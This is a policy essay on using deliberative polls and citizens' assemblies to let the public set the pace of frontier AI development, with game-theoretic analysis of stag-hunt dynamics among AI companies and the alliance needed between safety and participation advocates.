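A deliberative poll could be designed to test most of these explanations at once. The organisers would recruit about 1,000 people willing to attend, then randomly assign half to deliberate and half to a control group. They would need to pay people enough to stay, since unequal dropout between the groups, as in Meta's 2023 forum, could undo the benefit of random assignment.

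The briefing would give equal space to present harms and catastrophic risks. Advocates and sceptics of each concern would write their own arguments and check the other side's, because even a careful summary can favour one side. In its questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) introduced fears about attacks on energy grids and weapons systems by saying that some concerns were "long term or hypothetical". A sceptic would find that description fair, but someone who expects such attacks within a few years would not. Half of the discussion groups could start with present harms and half with catastrophic risks, so that organisers can measure the effect of order.

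Everyone, including the control group, would complete the same ballot before and after:

| Question | Possible answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| What worries you most about AI? | In the person's own words, before they see the other questions | Salience |
| How would you divide 100 points of government effort between these six dangers? | Scams and false information; lost jobs; bias and loss of privacy; AI-designed weapons that cause mass death; AI-assisted attacks on essential services that cause mass death; AI systems that permanently escape human control | Priority |
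| What should happen to the development of AI more capable than today's? | Speed it up; carry on as now; slow it down; stop until independent experts judge it safe; ban it permanently; not sure | Support for a halt |
| Would you give the same answer if it delayed new medical treatments by five years? | Yes; no; not sure | Willingness to pay a cost |

Present harms and catastrophic risks each have three lines on the ballot, so someone who divides the 100 points evenly gives 50 to each kind. If the ballot listed five present harms and one catastrophic risk, the same person would give catastrophe only 17 points, and that low priority would be a result of how the organisers wrote the list.

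A sample of 500 people in each half would be large enough to estimate the effect of deliberation with a margin of error of about 2 points, assuming that the points people give to catastrophe have a standard deviation of 20 and that the correlation between first and second answers is 0.6. The margin would be slightly larger because members of a discussion group influence one another.

If people who deliberated gave catastrophe fewer points than the control group did, learning would be a plausible reason for the forums' silence about it. If people gave catastrophe many points but rarely mentioned it in their own words, a better explanation would be that it did not readily come to mind. A large difference between groups that discussed the subjects in different orders would show how easily organisers can steer the result.

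Before the final ballot, the groups would also write recommendations, as a citizens' assembly does. Researchers could then compare those recommendations with how the same people divided their points. If participants gave catastrophe 40 points out of 100 but left it out of their recommendations, its absence from other assemblies' recommendations would be very weak evidence about what their members feared.

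## 2026: proposals to let citizens set the pace of AI, and the alliance they would need

None of the twelve forums compared above asked participants how fast companies should develop the most capable AI systems. In September 2026 Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a global citizens' assembly on that question. It would need the backing of both people who want the public to have a say over AI and people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe, two movements that don't naturally work together. A month earlier, Landemore had been dismissive of the second movement's main message.

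### From "doomism" to the pace of AI

Landemore has argued since at least June 2023 that citizens chosen by lot should help govern AI. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made that case in Fortune. That November, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and John Tasioulas took the episode as a sign that companies were too caught up in internal politics to deal with AI's risks. They also considered governments too slow, so they proposed that citizens' assemblies hold the companies to account.

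In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI towards benefiting society. Landemore replied in Noema the following month that the signatories had given society no part in the steering. She complained similarly that *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of a race to superintelligence, treated the public as people to protect from a catastrophe that elites would manage for them. "Doomism and competitiveness anxiety are terrible organizing principles," she wrote. In her view, people are moved by a positive story that they helped to write.

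She objected to using fear to bring people together, but she didn't deny the danger. The same essay says that world leaders need to protect people from extinction. Her objection resembles the advice of campaigners who found that extinction messages move few people to act.

Her alternative was a global constitution for AI, written in three stages:

1. Within months, AI models would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want the technology to do and what it should never do. The models would draft a minimal statement from the answers and show where regions disagree.
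2. People from around the world would discuss the draft online with one another, helped by AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
3. Over several years, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

Landemore thought that a model summarising the world's opinions in the first stage might distort them. She cited an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models' apparent values were sometimes more secular or more individualist than those of any society in an 88-country survey. The slower stages would correct the faster ones if there was time. No court could enforce the result, which Landemore compared to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a document that governments and campaigners invoke. She suggested that those who refused to take part might lose access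 to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators. Eleven days later, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the companies could not simply agree to slow down, because none could trust the others to do it. They proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

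The August plan was about what AI is for and relied on the companies to run its first stage. The September plan is about how fast AI should advance and excludes the companies. Its main instrument is a global assembly, which Landemore had put last in August because there might not be time for one. She does not seem to have dropped the earlier plan, since she was still discussing a global consultation on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in October (Landemore, 2026).

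The two authors do not want all AI to slow down. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records Tang telling a Japanese television programme that translation tools and other AI known to be safe should keep accelerating, and that they should get the computing power meant for systems "even further beyond our understanding than rockets". An assembly that followed this advice would have to say which systems it wanted to slow, a harder question than the ones pollsters ask about AI as a whole.

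### The stag hunt in numbers

Landemore and Tang describe a race among AI companies within a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang think both races look more like stag hunts than prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a party of hunters can bring down a stag only if every one of them stays at his post. Any hunter could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. No hunter prefers the hare, so he chases it only if he stops believing that the others will stay.

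Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Two companies each choose whether to pace, meaning to develop AI slowly enough to make it safe, or to race. The table shows what the choice is worth to one of them:

| The company's choice | If its rival paces | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so it should pace only if *p* is above 75%. At 70%, pacing is worth 2.8, so the company races even though it would much rather they both paced.

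Every additional rival makes this harder. Suppose the company has four rivals, and any one of them could ruin the slowdown by racing. If each is 90% likely to pace, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 66%. Each would have to be about 93% likely to pace before the company could safely join them.

### What a trusted witness would change

Landemore and Tang's remedy is assurance, which they say requires verification and a witness whom all parties believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verification. But they would work by arrangement with the companies and judge them against limits the companies set, so their reports would not reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will produce meaningful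 oversight.

Suppose a company starts out 60% confident that its rival is pacing. A witness who inspects the rival would correctly clear it 95% of the time if it is pacing, and would wrongly clear it 20% of the time if it is racing. After a clean report, the chance that the rival is pacing is

(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 88%

and the company should pace too. If the witness wrongly cleared a racing company 70% of the time, a clean report would raise the chance only to 67%, and the company should go on racing. Independence alone won't help if the witness misses most of the cheating.

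Reports also have to be public. A company doubts its rival partly because the rival doubts the company, and a private report to one of them leaves the other's doubts in place.

Early warning that the rival had broken the agreement would also let the company start racing again before it lost everything. Pacing alone might then be worth 2 instead of 0, and the chance of the rival pacing would need to exceed only 50%.

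Technical evaluators would have to inspect the data centres, because citizens chosen by lot can't. The assembly might appoint the evaluators, set the limits they check and hear their reports in public. Its main contribution would be its independence from both sides.

### When racing pays more than pacing together

The argument fails if a company gains more by racing against a rival that paces than by pacing alongside it. If racing earned 5 instead of 3 in the "if its rival paces" column, it would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A company would then race even if it were certain that its rival would pace. Both companies would race and get 3 each, when they could have had 4 each by pacing. This is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and even a completely trustworthy witness can't solve it.

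Some of the players seem to see the race this way. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI, wins".

Penalties could restore cooperation. If anyone who races loses 2 points, through sanctions or restricted chip supplies, racing is worth 3 points against a rival that paces and 1 against a rival that races. Pacing is then the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to pace. But Landemore and Tang say the way out of a stag hunt "is not coercion", and an assembly has no power to punish anyone.

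Fear of the outcome could have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose winning the race is worth 5, but racing may end in a catastrophe worth 0 to everybody. If the chance of catastrophe is above 20%, racing against a pacing rival is worth less than 4 on average, and the game is a stag hunt again. Landemore and Tang assume something like this when they write that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, "the leader included". Their plan therefore depends on someone convincing presidents and chief executives that a race is very dangerous. The people who have tried hardest to do so are those whose message Landemore had called doomism.

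### What each side could gain

Safety advocates can already cite polls, including five from 2026, compared by Hendrix, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. A minister can also object that the respondents never heard about the costs of slowing down. That objection would not apply to an assembly that had spent several weekends hearing about delayed medicines and competition with China and still voted to slow down.

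Such a mandate could also fill a gap in what AI workers have asked for. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wanted society to have the option of gaining time, but did not say who should decide when to use that option.

Letting citizens set the pace of AI appeals to participation advocates because it would give the public an important decision. Companies have consulted people about chatbots' memory and how AI glasses should behave. Snohomish County in Washington State has asked residents about its own use of AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on the question and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. These are reasonable subjects, but advocates who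 believe the public should govern AI will eventually want people to be consulted about the systems that could change everyone's life.

The two sides also share a worry about power that does not depend on expecting a machine takeover. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warned that once AI can replace human labour, powerful people will lose their incentive to invest in everyone else, much as rulers with oil revenue can ignore their citizens. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, by an advocate of government by lot, takes up the warning and proposes citizens' assemblies as part of the answer.

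### Shared demands

At least four demands would serve both movements:

| Demand | Use to safety advocates | Use to participation advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | A company that slows down would not lose its place to one that refuses | Companies could not ignore what citizens decide |
| Independent evaluation | Evaluators could find dangerous abilities before release | Citizens would not have to take a company's word |
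| Human oversight | People could stop a system that misbehaves | People would keep the final say that forum participants have asked for |
| Disclosure of incidents | Small failures can warn of larger ones | Assembly members could judge risks that companies now know more about |

The two sides could later disagree about human oversight, because one may mean customers approving what an agent does for them and the other may mean people controlling the agents inside a company's own laboratory. A joint campaign would need to name both kinds of oversight, or one partner could get the law it wanted and leave.

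Campaigners against catastrophic risk have already made broader alliances than this one. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its signatories include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon had both called for stronger oversight of AI at the Pro-Human Assembly, a campaign event rather than a citizens' assembly. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

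### Where the alliance could split

A ban on superintelligence is an obvious source of conflict in this alliance. Campaigners who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone want it banned whatever an assembly says, while participation advocates can't demand a particular verdict before the members have met. At most, the two groups can jointly ask that the assembly's options include a ban, along with continuing at the current pace and speeding up.

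They would also have to agree on what comes first. A four-day assembly can't give equal time to superintelligence, hiring software, deepfakes and jobs. In the Japanese interview, Tang offered one way to connect these subjects, saying that any irreversible damage AI does is very bad "whether or not it causes extinction". That would cover a permanent loss of human control and perhaps the collapse of trust in elections. It would be less useful to someone mainly worried about being unfairly rejected for a flat, which is serious but usually reversible.

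The proposals also disagree about who should convene an assembly. In August Landemore wanted technology companies to start the process and the United Nations to host the final assembly, so that the companies would not end up owning it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) rejects any founding role for the industry, or for the universities it increasingly funds, on the grounds that "only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful". It assigns that role to civil society. But civil society groups also have causes to advance. The organisers of the People's Panel in 2023 had publicly criticised the summit that their panel reviewed, and a safety organisation that convened an assembly on extinction would likewise be suspected of bias.

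*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Effective Altruism Forum essay on messages about AI, proposes a looser arrangement in which the public makes the issue impossible for politicians to ignore and experts write the rules. It cites a recent British AI bill whose imprecise, emotive definitions did not stand up to expert scrutiny. This division of roles would suit many safety advocates. Participation advocates might object that citizens would supply the pressure while others made the decisions, which is close to what Landemore disliked about *AI 2027*.

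### An assembly may choose speed

The Belgian panel wanted Europe to move faster on AI, and participants in Meta's forums became more favourable to it. A global assembly could be even keener. Most of the polls that show support for slowing down are American, but if an assembly of 1,000 people mirrored the world's population, only about 40 members would be American, while about 170 would come from China and 180 from India. In Meta's forums, Indians and Nigerians were much keener on AI than Americans.

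Safety advocates can reply that people may like a chatbot and still want limits on far more powerful systems, the distinction Tang draws, but nobody has tested this on a global sample. They can also say that a vote for speed would change nothing because companies are already racing. That reply is too easy, because such a vote would give every company a ready answer to the polls, and safety advocates would have supported it.

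So they would have to decide beforehand how to respond to a defeat. Someone who expects extinction can't honestly promise to stop campaigning after losing a vote, but they could promise to acknowledge the result and not attack the assembly as illegitimate. If they won't promise that, participation advocates have little reason to trust them as partners.

### An assembly may be there to ratify a conclusion

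Landemore and Tang introduce their proposal by saying that slogans won't slow the development of dangerous AI but a citizens' assembly could. Since they openly hope the assembly will choose to slow it, a reader in Beijing or Washington could fairly ask whether the members would be free to decide otherwise.

Organisers could reduce the suspicion by letting someone else run the assembly, giving supporters of faster development an equal share of the briefing, and putting "speed up" on the ballot. They would also need to publish the result whatever it was, and say in advance that they would.

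A narrow choice of options can have the same effect as a biased briefing. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council that would choose three constitutions for AI models and include 100 representative citizens serving two-year terms. Members would get three months of training, far more than any forum described so far has offered. But they would choose from texts written by others, including the leading AI companies, and experts from government and industry would compile their training materials. If every text were based on the assumption that AI development will continue, the council could not object to it, however well its members understood AI.

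### Citizens can't judge technical facts

Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August, deals with this objection by dividing AI governance into four tasks:

| Task | Role for an assembly | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk it will bear | Full | This is a judgement about collective purposes, and there is time to make it |
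| Diagnose a technical incident | None | The work is urgent and specialised, and sharing the details could be dangerous |
| Choose an emergency response | Set limits in advance | Officials must act quickly but within bounds that the public has accepted |
| Review whether institutions acted legitimately | Full | Members can compare what officials did with agreed standards |

Xiyue's example of the first task is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into policies while debating who should bear the cost. For the third, an assembly might decide in advance that a regulator may shut down an AI model for 30 days, provided the regulator publishes its reasons within a week. Officials could then act in an emergency without consulting anyone first, and the assembly could examine their decision afterwards.

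Setting the pace of AI doesn't fit neatly into one of these tasks. Suppose an assembly decides that a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is the most it will accept from a new system. Three teams of evaluators then put the chance at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 20. The system could be released under the first estimate but not under the other two, so whoever picks the evaluators also decides whether it is released. Experts on AI risk disagree this much, and more testing may not settle their disagreement.

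Despite the disagreement, the assembly can decide who bears the burden of proof. It could let a company proceed unless most evaluators consider the system too dangerous, or only when all of them consider it safe enough. That choice requires no knowledge of how models work. It depends on how people weigh the harm of a needless delay against the harm of a catastrophe, and citizens are as entitled to judge that as anyone.

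### Assemblies go home

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises Landemore's approach on different grounds. It argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to randomly selected groups that meet for a limited time, and should look instead at the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. This matters for a slowdown because a witness has to keep watching for as long as anyone might cheat, and the panels described so far dispersed after a few days or weekends. A standing assembly with rotating members would answer part of the criticism.

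A citizens' assembly would still need support from people outside it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that a disaster may start regulation but an organised public sustains it. A petition to repeal Britain's Online Safety Act gathered more than half a million signatures, and Parliament debated repeal and rejected it. The author attributes the rejection to cross-party support for child safety. This may be the best practical reason for an alliance, because forty or even 1,000 assembly members can't defend their decision for ten years, but campaign groups, unions and parents' organisations might.

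### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

The United Nations has started to build institutions that could receive an assembly's conclusions. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the General Assembly set up two in August 2025: a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where countries try to reach a shared view.

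The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into this system. Connected by Data, which ran the People's Panel, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly, India's Digital Empowerment Foundation and Ugandan Women in AI. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and reported on events in Geneva, and on 31 July it published recommendations on how the next Global Dialogue could support a citizens' track. In September it held workshops, online and in San Francisco, to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. The campaign is still asking for citizens to have a formal role in the Dialogue.

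This approach starts with many local conversations, while Landemore and Tang want a single global body. The two could be combined. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang argued that a random sample of the world's population saves time, but that everyone who isn't invited needs other ways to contribute what they know. Local assemblies could give them one, and could also tell a global assembly which dangers people raise unprompted.

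The campaign's stated goals are about who gets a voice, and they don't mention the pace of AI or catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, which all signed the Pro-Human Declaration, are not among the supporters listed on the campaign's home page. Perhaps nobody has invited them, but their absence suggests that the alliance Landemore and Tang need hardly exists yet, at least at the United Nations.

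### Who has agreed to be bound

The pledges of September 2026 fall well short of promising to obey citizens. Amodei and Altman offered evaluators access to their systems, and Amodei spoke of "democratic coordination" on safety limits but did not offer to let an assembly set them. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea of pacing, but Stokel-Walker notes that they did not help with the details. The American government rejected any slowdown. Landemore's August essay asks governments for "a commitment to take action based on the results", so she evidently thought they had not yet made one.

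Local and national governments have been cautious with assemblies too. Snohomish County invited its residents to help shape its AI policy, but New America's account mentions no promise to adopt what they recommended. A government that does make a promise may not keep it. President Macron said he would pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected some of them.

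A conditional promise might be easier to get. Anthropic, for example, could promise to follow an assembly's limits once OpenAI and Google had signed the same promise, and only while inspectors found that all three were complying. In the stag hunt, a company does worst if it slows down alone, and this promise would protect it from that except during the time between a rival's cheating and its detection. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did has little excuse for refusing to sign.
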